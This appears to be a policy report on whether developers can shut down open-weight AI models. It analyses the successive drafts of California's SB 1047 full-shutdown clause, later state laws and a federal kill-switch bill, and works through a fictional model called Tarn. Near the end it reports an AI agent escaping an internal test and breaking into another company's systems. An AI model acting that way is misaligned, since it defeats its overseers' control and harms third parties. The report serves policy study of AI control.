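# Open-weight models and the limits of AI shutdown guarantees

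## Who can stop a copy of an AI model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone may download. A shutdown guarantee is a developer's promise, or legal duty, to be able to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous. Such a guarantee is hard to give for an open-weight model because a developer can stop only the copies it controls, and after it publishes the weights, most copies may be on other people's machines. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown", but according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, that duty excluded copies of released weights in other people's hands. Any later law or company promise must also set out which copies it covers, and that depends on what a copy of a model is and what it takes to stop one.

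### Weights and the machines that run them

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies those lists by its weights many times, and converts the result into the next word. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the output is close to the target. The final weights are saved in a file. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) prints the first few numbers from the file for Meta's Llama 3 70b (0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004 and so on) and observes that they cannot do anything on their own. The code that uses them is fewer than 300 lines long.

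The hardware needed to run an open-weight model is harder to get than the model file. Llama 3 70B has about 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes in a common format that uses two bytes per weight. The file fits on a portable drive, but running the model at a useful speed takes several specialised chips. Anyone who has the file, the code and enough memory can run the model without any connection to the company that trained it.

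Users of a hosted model never receive its weights, which stay on machines belonging to the developer or to a cloud company working for it. Users send text to these machines over the network, and the machines run the model and send back the answer. To stop the model, the developer can end the processes that have loaded the weights into memory, close the network route, or revoke customers' access keys. These actions affect machines and accounts but leave the weights unchanged.

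Howard argued that the law should regulate deployment and not the release of weights, since only a system that someone has built and set running can cause harm. He describes the technology correctly, but his conclusion overlooks a problem with shutdown, because releasing the weights determines who will be able to switch the running system off.

Many current systems are agents, in which an ordinary program carries out the model's requests, such as sending an email or placing an order. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous technology, Perez (2026) points out that a model's output becomes an action only when that program executes it, and that conventional measures will halt the program whatever the model produces. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent: the model, its interfaces to outside tools, the server that runs the program, the servers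 that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different parties usually control them. The customer's program keeps running on its existing instructions if the model's provider stops answering requests, and shutting down that program leaves the model available to everyone else. Neither step undoes actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

### Four acts that pass for a shutdown

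Stopping a running model means ending the computation on particular machines. It is easy to undo: an engineer loads the file again.

Cutting off users closes their accounts but can leave the machines running. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys vendors' controls, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, can slow, suspend or end access for an organisation that breaks its usage policy. A developer can also cut off all users at once. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it closed both models to everyone. Because the weights still existed, Anthropic could restore access in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

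Withdrawing a model here means ending its official distribution. For a hosted model, this largely means cutting off users, since the service was the only official way to reach it. OpenAI gives notice before it retires a model, though the length of notice varies. For an open-weight model, withdrawal means taking down the download page, which doesn't affect the copies people already have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Developers can also distribute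 a model without relying on a site that someone could close. A 2024 report on openly available weights by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a protocol that passes files directly between users.

Deleting the stored file of weights prevents a restart if no backup survives, but the authorities may want the weights kept. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers to preserve the weights when an official orders a stop, presumably so that investigators can examine them.

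### How a model multiplies

Copying a file is the simplest way to make a second model from an existing one. Other methods vary in how much of the original they preserve.

| Result | What someone does | Does it contain the original weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copy | Duplicates the file | Yes, unchanged |
| Compressed copy | Stores each weight with less precision (quantization) or removes some weights (pruning) | Yes, rounded or in part |
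| Adapter | Trains a small set of extra weights that works on top of the original | No, but it is useless without a copy of the original |
| Fine-tune | Continues training from the existing weights on new examples | Yes, in altered form |
| Merge | Combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging | Yes, blended with the others |
| Distilled model | Trains another model to imitate the original's outputs | Usually not |

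Compression lets more people run a model. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes shrinks Llama 3 70b from 140 gigabytes to 35, which a well-equipped desktop computer can handle. Fine-tuning lets more people change a model because it takes much less time than the original training, about 0.03 per cent as long in one case that Howard describes.

Plain copies, compressed copies, fine-tunes and merges are all derivatives, meaning models made from another model's weights. An adapter file is not a model by itself, but combined with the original it behaves as a fine-tune and counts as one. A distilled model may not be a derivative. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes distillation as training a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher", and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used the written reasoning of its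 large model R1 to fine-tune smaller ones. The student is a derivative of the teacher only if it started as a copy of it. Otherwise it has its own weights, or those of whatever model it started from, and would still run if someone deleted every file that holds the teacher's weights. Because distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, it can also be done to a hosted model whose weights have never been released or leaked.

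### Four classes of holder

Whether a developer can stop a given copy depends less on the kind of copy than on who holds it.

Copies that the developer runs itself are the easiest to stop. A contracted host, usually a cloud company, runs copies on the developer's behalf and must stop them when told to. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends preparing for this: a developer that does large training runs on rented hardware can set up a direct line to the cloud operator, so that the operator can physically shut down the hardware on request. This report calls copies held by the developer or a contracted host "developer-held copies".

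All other copies are held by third parties, whom the developer may or may not be able to identify. An identifiable third party might be a company that downloaded the weights and built a product on them. The developer can write to the company, revoke its licence or take it to court, but cannot shut the copy down directly. An unknown holder could be anyone from a hobbyist who downloaded the file anonymously to a thief. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates shutting down AI systems as relatively straightforward technically, as long as they are confined to data centres. If a rogue system has escaped, someone must first find out which hardware it is running on.

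Others may be able to stop a copy of a model even when its developer cannot. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that running an open-weight model at scale still takes specialised chips, which typically sit in large central clusters and cost more than most people can pay. Whoever operates such a cluster can stop what runs on it, and a government can put pressure on the operator. The extent of this control is a separate question from what the developer can promise.

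### One model, from first service to public release

Suppose a fictional company, Alder, trains a model called Tarn. When training ends, the only copies of the weights are on Alder's machines and in a few backups, so Alder can stop or delete every copy.

Alder opens a paid service for Tarn. It runs 300 copies on its own servers and, because those cannot meet demand, another 200 at a cloud company whose contract requires it to shut them down on Alder's instruction. All 500 are developer-held. A bank connects an agent to the service. The bank has no weights, and Alder can stop Tarn from answering it, but only the bank or whoever runs its servers can stop the bank's program. Another customer quietly saves a few hundred thousand of Tarn's answers and trains a small model on them. Alder has not lost control of Tarn's weights, but it cannot stop this distilled model.

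Some months later Alder licenses Tarn's weights to a hospital group, which wants to keep patient data on its own servers. The hospital is an identifiable third party. Alder can revoke the hospital's licence to run Tarn, but someone at the hospital still has to turn the servers off. If the licence had required the hospital to stop Tarn on Alder's order, the copy would count as developer-held, at least on paper.

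Then an intruder copies the weights from one of the backup machines, and Alder does not notice. Tarn is still officially a closed model, but an unknown thief now has a copy that only the thief can stop. If the police later identify the thief, they may seize the machine, but they will have trouble showing that it held the only stolen copy. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise concludes that once weights have passed to a limited group, authorities might be able to prevent further spread but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied the weights onward.

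The following year Alder publishes the weights, and people download them 20,000 times in the first month. A start-up fine-tunes Tarn and sells the result as a service on rented machines. The start-up can stop it, and so can the company that rents out the machines. Alder cannot, even if the same company hosts Alder's own 200 copies, because Alder's contract covers only the machines Alder pays for. A hobbyist compresses Tarn, merges it with another model and runs the result at home, where nobody else can switch it off without entering the house. When Alder regrets the release and takes down the download page, all of these copies keep running, though Alder can still stop its own 500 as easily as before.

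### What a shutdown test measures

In a shutdown test, an operator triggers a stop and measures what stopped and how fast. Coverage is the share of copies that stopped, or *S*/*N* if the operator's inventory lists *N* running copies and *S* of them stop. Time to stop should be measured from the order until the last copy halts, since an average can hide one slow copy. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard, which Perez cites, requires developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each takes to reach all endpoints. The test should also check whether the model stays stopped. Cloud software commonly restarts failed processes automatically, so a copy can come back after a test that ends as soon as the last one halts.

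Suppose Alder runs such a test a month after publishing Tarn's weights. All 500 copies stop within four minutes, and a day later none has come back. Coverage is 500/500, or 100 per cent. It would also have been 100 per cent before the theft and the public release, because *S* and *N* both leave out the hospital, the thief, the start-up and the hobbyist. Adding the 20,000 downloads to the denominator would lower coverage to about 2.4 per cent, but that figure would not mean much either, because some people who download a model never run it and others pass it on. As Casper and colleagues note, the spread of open-weight models is hard to track, so nobody can supply the true *N*.

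Alder's result is sound evidence about the machines that Alder runs or can order a host to stop. It is unclear what, if anything, the result proves about copies held by everyone else.

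## The full-shutdown clause in California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate on February 7, 2024. The bill regulated "covered models", defined mainly by the computation used to train them. The threshold was more than 10^26 basic arithmetic operations and, in later versions, a cost above $100 million. The most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of that computation, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard the bill in June. The drafters were therefore writing a shutdown duty for models that did not exist yet. They rewrote the definition of "full shutdown" at least three times before the bill passed, each time changing what the duty meant for a developer that wanted to publish its weights.

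### From everyone's copies to the developer's own

The first definition of full shutdown was the broadest. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, defined the term as halting a covered model, along with every copy and derivative of it, on any machine or storage device in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". A person could be an individual, a firm or any other non-governmental group. Read literally, this definition required a developer to be able to stop its model on anybody's computer. A developer that had published the weights could do this only if it had built in a remote off switch and every user had left the switch in place.

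A developer could end its shutdown duty only by certifying to the state that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, such as helping someone to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. This certificate was close to a condition of release for an open-weight developer. In its analysis, the committee later objected that developers had to make the judgment before training, when there was no model to examine, though the bill also let them try again after training. The April 16 text, by then the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), renamed the certificate a "limited duty exemption" and left the definition of full shutdown unchanged.

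On June 5 the California Legislature narrowed the clause by replacing "a person" with the developer or "a person that operates a computing cluster". The change suggests that the old wording had been a loose way of covering both, since cluster operators had their own shutdown duty. The definition no longer covered a copy on a hobbyist's computer, but it still covered one that a start-up ran on rented machines in a large cluster, because those machines were in the cluster operator's custody.

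The second change dealt with copies of that kind by excluding from full shutdown any covered model that someone had obtained under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. Open licences fit this description, since everyone who downloads the weights gets the same terms without asking. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a commentary on the amendments, connects the exclusion with a worry among proponents of open-source models that only closed models could meet the shutdown requirement. The exclusion might not cover a model whose developer approves each applicant before a download, since that approval could count as discretion. Stolen weights come with no licence, so a thief's copy on a rented cluster would have stayed within the definition of full shutdown.

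Under the June 5 text, a fine-tune also no longer counted as a derivative if it used more than 25 per cent of the computation spent on the original model. MultiState quotes the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who explained that a model above this threshold became the responsibility of whoever had changed it.

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the licence exclusion "unnecessarily difficult to interpret as drafted" and in any case insufficient. The Assembly committee's amendments of June 18 replaced the exclusion with a list, defining full shutdown as stopping "any of the following": the training of a covered model, a covered model, or all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer. The committee wanted developers to be able to build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model rather than into the model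 itself, and it wanted to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control.

In that list, "controlled" applied only to the derivatives, while "a covered model" had no limit on where it was running. This may have made little difference for plain downloads, because the bill classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy was exempt unless the developer controlled it. "A covered model" still included "the original", an odd category when the files are identical, and any fine-tune large enough to count as a new covered model, whoever held it. The phrase "any of the following" was also a drafting mistake, because read literally it meant that a developer that could only halt a training run had the capability the bill required.

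The earlier text exempted derivative models from most of the bill's duties and defined them to include unmodified copies, so a developer could have copied its model to different hardware and claimed that the copy was exempt. The committee closed this loophole by making developers responsible for derivatives too. If it had not limited this responsibility to derivatives the developers controlled, they would again have been responsible for copies held by others.

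By August 22 the California Legislature had corrected both faults in the list by changing "any" to "all" and adding "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model" too. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 and the Senate on August 29.

### What a developer had to be able to do

Section 22602(k) of the final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined full shutdown as ending the training of a covered model, the operation of a covered model controlled by a developer, and the operation of all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer. Section 22603(a)(2) required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training. The bill did not define "promptly" in minutes or hours.

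The bill required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but largely left them to decide when to do so. Every developer had to write a safety and security protocol, which set out how it would manage the model's risks and described "in detail the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". It then had to follow the protocol as written, review it each year, publish a redacted copy and show the full text to the state's Attorney General on request. A company could have chosen conditions that would rarely be met, but the Attorney General could have read them. No official could order a shutdown directly. The AI Kill Switch Act of 2026 would create that power.

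When carrying out a full shutdown, the developer had to "take into account, as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would badly damage security, the economy, public health or safety. If Alder needed to stop Tarn while a grid operator was using it to balance electricity supply, this proviso would not have forbidden Alder to cut the operator off or set a notice period. The proviso referred to "particular covered model derivatives", which suggests that the drafters expected developers to weigh some copies separately. It is unclear whether a developer could have left one copy running for a few hours and still claimed a full shutdown.

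The Attorney General could sue over any violation, but the large penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. If a developer lacked the shutdown capability but no such harm or threat had resulted, the realistic remedy was an injunction. The June text had expressly allowed courts to order a full shutdown and the deletion of weights. The final text mentioned only injunctions and any other relief a court thought appropriate, which probably still allowed a judge to order a developer to shut down its own copies.

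Even so, the clause would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. For SB 53, a later California bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed only that developers disclose whether they had that ability.

### An audit, but no drill

The final bill required considerable testing, nearly all of it focused on the model's behaviour. The protocol had to identify a procedure for evaluating whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, and explain how that procedure accounted for later modifications. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. No clause required the developer to carry out a trial shutdown and measure what stopped.

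The annual audit was the closest the bill came to requiring a shutdown test. From January 1, 2026, a developer would have had to hire an independent auditor to check its compliance with all of section 22603, including the shutdown duty. The auditor would have had to assess the steps the developer had taken and its internal controls. A conscientious auditor might have asked for a demonstration, but nothing in the bill would have made an audit defective for relying on a diagram of the system and a signed procedure. The officer who signed the annual statement of compliance would have had to describe any "testing or other evaluation" behind it, but could have described a review of documents.

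The state could have filled this gap by regulation. The Government Operations Agency was to issue binding audit requirements by January 1, 2027, a year after the first audits were due, and could have included a shutdown test. A clean audit report in 2026 would have shown that the auditor believed the shutdown capability existed, which is weaker evidence than the timed exercise Alder runs on its 500 copies.

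### The undefined word

The word "controlled" limits the developer's duty, but the bill never defined it. Alder clearly controls the copies of Tarn on its own servers, and almost as clearly controls those at its contracted cloud company. Earlier drafts had settled the cloud case by naming any computer "remotely provided by agreement", but the June rewrite dropped those words.

The hospital group that runs Tarn under a negotiated licence is a harder case. Alder's right to revoke that licence is a form of legal control, but it is probably not enough, since the clause required prompt action and a lawsuit can take months. On the more natural reading, a developer controls a copy if it runs the machine or can order whoever runs it to stop. The clause would then have covered only the developer-held copies.

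That reading makes the duty nearly circular, because a developer must be able to stop only the copies that it is already able to stop. If Alder licensed Tarn to ten cloud companies and left the right to order a stop out of every contract, it would have owed less than a more careful rival that had included the right. Two provisions might have helped a court to resist this reading. One directed that the act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The other required courts to disregard corporate formalities if affiliated companies had arranged themselves to limit liability unreasonably, so Alder probably could not have avoided the duty by moving the servers into a subsidiary. Neither provision clearly applied to an ordinary contract with an unrelated host, so the outcome there would have depended on how broadly a judge was willing to read the word.

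A smaller oddity is that the definition referred to models controlled by "a developer", whereas the duties elsewhere concerned derivatives controlled by "the developer". A rival that had trained its own covered model and also ran a downloaded copy of Tarn was certainly "a developer", so a literal reading would have required Alder to be able to stop the rival's copy. A court would almost certainly have rejected that result, because it makes little sense to require one company to be able to shut down another's machines.

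### The second reach: companies that rent out computing

The bill's shutdown requirements also applied to some copies that no model developer controlled. Section 22604(a)(6) required anyone who operated a "computing cluster" to be able to promptly shut down any resources that a customer was using to train or operate models under the customer's control. This duty applied whether the model was Tarn, a fine-tune of Tarn or something unrelated, and whether or not it was a covered model. If a thief stole Tarn's weights and rented enough machines to run them, the company renting out the machines would have had to be able to cut the thief off, even though Alder could not.

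The duty applied only if two conditions held. First, the machines had to form a cluster with networking of more than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, which would take tens of thousands of the best chips of 2024. At peak speed, such a cluster could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Second, the customer had to be using computing resources "that would be sufficient to train a covered model". The bill did not specify a period over which to count those resources. A modest service that ran for long enough would eventually have used as much computation as a training run, and an operator could reasonably have disagreed with the Attorney General about whether the duty then applied.

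Many hosts had no such duty, including cloud companies with smaller clusters and firms that ran models on their own hardware and so had no customer. Even on a large cluster, the start-up that sells its version of Tarn from a few rented machines would not have met the second condition, at least not soon. A heavier user could have spread its copies over several hosts, so that each host saw only part of the use. Machines running separate copies of a model do not need the fast links to one another that machines training a single model need.

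The bill also gave operators almost no guidance on when to act, which would have left a few large companies to decide almost everything about how the shutdown capability was used. The June 5 text had tied that capability to "an emergency", but the committee removed the phrase. Unlike developers, operators did not have to publish conditions for a shutdown, and the annual audit covered only the developers' section of the bill. The fine for a first violation could not exceed $50,000.

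### Copies, fine-tunes and a $10 million condition

For the developer's duty, ancestry did matter, because full shutdown covered a developer's "covered model derivatives". The final bill listed four kinds:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with modifications unrelated to fine-tuning;
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million;
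- a copy combined with other software.

Every item on the list is a copy, so a distilled model with its own weights seems to fall outside it. The bill as introduced had a more open definition. It defined a derivative as a model derived from another, "including" copies and combinations, and excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model. A lawyer could have argued that a student model trained on Tarn's outputs was not entirely independent. The final definition closed off that argument with the words "means any of the following". The final bill still required developers to consider whether someone could use their model to create another covered model in a dangerous way. That would include some distillation, but only if the resulting model was itself above the threshold.

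The fine-tuning item has a stranger limit, because it covers a fine-tune only if the cost "exceeds" $10 million. The bill's main threshold implies a price of about $1 million for every 10^24 operations ($100 million for 10^26). At that price, the item covers fine-tunes costing between $10 million and $30 million, but almost all fine-tuning is much cheaper. At the 0.03 per cent in Howard's example, fine-tuning a $100 million model would cost about $30,000. In a similar comparison, the committee's analysis estimated that OpenAI's models begin to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text), while leaked figures put the training of GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens.

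This looks like a drafting slip. The June version of the item had no cost condition. Between then and August 22, the Legislature added a $10 million condition to the separate rule for when a fine-tune becomes a new covered model. The condition makes sense there because it spares people who fine-tune on a small budget from a developer's duties. The same words also appear in the definition of a derivative, where they have the opposite effect. Cheap fine-tunes should be the ones that remain derivatives of the original, and a drafter who wanted that result would have written "does not exceed".

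The strongest evidence that the wording was a mistake is its literal effect on a developer's own products. Companies fine-tune a model before they sell it as a service. If Alder spent $2 million on that step, the version its customers used would be neither a derivative nor a new covered model under the fine-tuning rules, and Alder could claim it had no duty to be able to shut that version down. It is hard to believe anybody intended this. It is easier to imagine a deliberate concession on other people's cheap fine-tunes, because industry groups strongly objected to liability for downstream uses, but that concession would have undone much of the committee's work on derivatives.

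A court might have avoided this result in other ways. It could have treated a small fine-tune inside an app as "a copy combined with other software", which it arguably is. It could also have counted the original training run toward the fine-tune's total, which would then exceed 10^26 operations and make the fine-tune a covered model itself. The second argument goes too far, because it would make the bill's separate rule for large fine-tunes unnecessary.

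### Who had to be able to stop each copy

Suppose Tarn is a covered model and Alder has published its weights. The table applies the bill's final text to seven versions of this scenario. "Large operator" means a company whose cluster meets the bill's definition and whose customer uses enough computing power to trigger the second duty.

| Version of Tarn | Did Alder have to be able to stop it? | Did anyone else? |
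|---|---|---|
| Alder's own service | Yes | No |
| Copies at a partner's host | Yes, if Alder can order the host to stop them; otherwise doubtful | The host, if it is a large operator |
| A copy that a stranger downloaded | No | Only a large operator, if the copy runs there |
| A start-up's fine-tune, costing $30,000 | No | Only a large operator, if it runs there |
| Another company's fine-tune, using 4 × 10^25 operations and costing $40 million | No | That company, for the copies it controls, as the developer of a new covered model; also a large operator that hosts it |
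| A distilled model with its own weights | No | Its maker, only if its training passes the threshold for a covered model; also a large operator that hosts it |
| Stolen weights | No | Only a large operator, if the thief runs them there |

If Alder itself had made the $30,000 fine-tune for its own service, the answer would be no under the literal wording, which contains the suspected slip, but yes under any sensible reading.

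The bill would have required Alder to protect the weights before the theft, with safeguards suited to attackers as capable as a well-funded state agency. Once Alder learned of a theft that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, it would have had 72 hours to report it to the Attorney General. The bill relied on prevention and notice for stolen copies because a developer could not have met a duty to stop them.

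### The kill-switch dispute and the release bar

Opponents read the shutdown clause as requiring every powerful model to have an off switch that its developer could use. The Chamber of Commerce argued that developers "must build 'full shutdown' capabilities into their models" and might be liable for uses they could not control. It said that both the requirement and the possible liability would make it harder to publish weights, and that the user who intended the harm should be liable instead.

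Wiener first responded to the objection with the licence exclusion of June 5, and the committee's rewrite was the second response. In its analysis, the committee wrote that the bill required shutdown capabilities only for models that developers controlled, and told the open-source community that downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The critics had been right about the February text, which could be read to cover every privately held computer, but their objection no longer applied to the bill's text by late August. A developer could publish a model's weights and still fully satisfy section 22603(a)(2) by keeping the ability to stop its own copies.

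The critics' broader fear, that the bill would discourage open releases, had a better basis in section 22603(c). It barred a developer from making a covered model or a derivative available for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The rule covered both hosted and open-weight models, but it would have been harder to meet for open-weight models. A company that hosts its model can argue that it will watch for misuse, close accounts and, if necessary, shut the service down. If it publishes the weights instead, it has to show that the risk is acceptable without those measures, and after other people have tried to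 remove the model's safeguards.

So the bill still regulated open-weight models despite its exemption for other people's copies, but the decisive judgment came just before release. That timing seems right, since the developer can no longer keep every copy within reach after release. The drawback is that the judgment depends on a forecast. Amendments softened the standard from whether a model "can cause or enable" a critical harm, in the June text, to whether it "will cause or materially enable" one, in the final text. The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

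The mistake about cheap fine-tunes would also have affected the bill's prohibition on release. The prohibition referred to derivatives, and a developer could have argued that a model stripped of its safeguards for $30,000 was not a derivative. That argument would have been somewhat weaker because the bill separately required developers to assess the risks of modifications after training, including fine-tuning at any price.

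The committee defended the requirements as "not onerous", saying that they applied only to models costing more than $100 million and would bar release only in extreme cases. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, registered its support on condition that the bill be amended. The Chamber of Progress, an industry association, argued that favourable treatment of derivative models would encourage companies to build on the largest existing models, leaving fewer new ones. The committee's decision to make developers responsible for derivatives partly addressed this concern, but someone who fine-tuned another company's model cheaply still had none of a developer's duties.

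### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' tracker entry, *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even a large model's basic functions, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions.

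These objections were to the bill's threshold and would have applied whatever the shutdown clause said, but the threshold also helped determine who would have had a shutdown duty. A small model distilled from Tarn could have been dangerous in some narrow field, and SB 1047 would not have required its maker to be able to turn it off.

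## How later laws and bills draw the line

Since the veto of SB 1047, California and New York have both enacted laws on the most powerful AI models, but neither requires developers to be able to shut a model down. A federal bill of July 2026 would revive that duty for a few large companies. The European Union's 2024 AI Act instead lets a regulator ask for the recall of a model already on the market. None of these texts repeats SB 1047's limit to models "controlled by a developer", so it is unclear whether the federal bill's shutdown duty and the EU Act's recall provision cover downloaded weights.

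### California's SB 53: the disclosure that disappeared

In 2025 Senator Wiener returned with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but mostly lets them choose their own precautions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, reports that Wiener agreed to an amendment on shutdown. The amendment would require a developer to disclose whether it could promptly shut down copies of models "owned and controlled by the large developer", but the developer could answer no and still comply.

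The committee reasoned that open-weight models "cannot be fully shut down under any circumstance", and that the disclosure should therefore apply only to developers who kept control of the model. It assumed that a developer controls either every copy of a model or none. The amendment's wording was better because it referred to copies. Under that wording, Alder would have been responsible for its own 500 copies of Tarn even after publishing the weights.

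The final bill did not include the disclosure. Amendments of September 5 recast the bill, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the main changes in a second analysis that month. The amendments removed mandatory audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and simplified the disclosure requirements. The list does not mention shutdown, so the clause was probably dropped as part of that simplification. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

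As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a safety framework covering ten topics. A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The topic closest to shutdown is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". Alder could describe a shutdown procedure under that heading or leave it out.

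If Alder did describe one, it would have to follow that description, because the law requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework. A promise there to stop every hosted copy within ten minutes would become a legal duty. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. If Alder claimed after 20,000 downloads that it could shut down "all copies of Tarn", the claim would be hard to defend.

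The law has no rule specifically for copies outside the developer's control, but several provisions affect them:

- To "deploy" a model includes making it available for modification or copying, so Alder must publish a transparency report when it releases Tarn's weights.
- The framework must cover the security of "unreleased model weights", a requirement that stops applying to Tarn's weights on publication.
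- A developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" its frontier models within 15 days of discovering it. If a downloaded copy of Tarn escaped its user's control and killed someone, Alder would probably have to report an incident that it had no means of stopping.

The enacted law covers theft more narrowly than the July text, which treated any unauthorised copying of the weights as a reportable incident. A theft is now reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The intruder's copying of Tarn from a backup machine would therefore not be reportable until someone was hurt.

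SB 53 mostly leaves out people who build on someone else's model. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The start-up that spent $30,000 fine-tuning Tarn has not used that much itself, and the computing power used to train Tarn does not count toward its total. Similarly, the maker of a distilled model has duties only if its own computation passes the threshold.

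### New York's RAISE Act and the distillation clause

New York's legislators tried to cover distilled models. An early text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, published by the New York State Senate, defined a "frontier model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, or one made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model that met that test. The distillation route had no minimum cost, so a student who spent $200 training a small model on Tarn's answers would have made a frontier model under that text.

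The version that passed in 2025 added a floor, so that a distilled model counted as a frontier model only if its computing cost exceeded $5 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Even above that floor, the clause had less effect than it appears to, because the Act placed its main duties on "large developers", meaning those that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A start-up that distilled Tarn for $6 million would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The clause would have applied mainly to companies like Alder that distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper products.

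The definition also covered only one generation of distillation. According to the New York State Senate's text of the 2025 Act, the teacher model had to be a frontier model under the computation test, so a model distilled from a distilled model was outside the definition, however capable it was.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the original article. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that a revenue test replaced the spending test for large developers. Enforcement starts on January 1, 2027.

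The amendment probably removed the distillation clause too. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York took its developer categories from California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) reports that the two laws have "identical scopes" apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's, and that both use the same computation threshold. A commentary in the National Law Review does treat distilled models as explicitly covered, but it predates the signing of the amendment and may describe the 2025 text. A distilled model therefore probably now falls under New York law only if it passes the computation threshold itself.

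Both state laws may also be short-lived. DWT points out that an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and that the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

### The AI Kill Switch Act: a duty on operators

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The bill's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI complaining that "no law guarantees" that the leading companies can shut their systems down. His complaint is consistent with the state laws, which leave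 shutdown to each developer.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the copy on Lieu's website dated July 13, would place its duties on a "covered entity" that runs a "covered technology". A covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. To be a covered entity, a company must meet three conditions:

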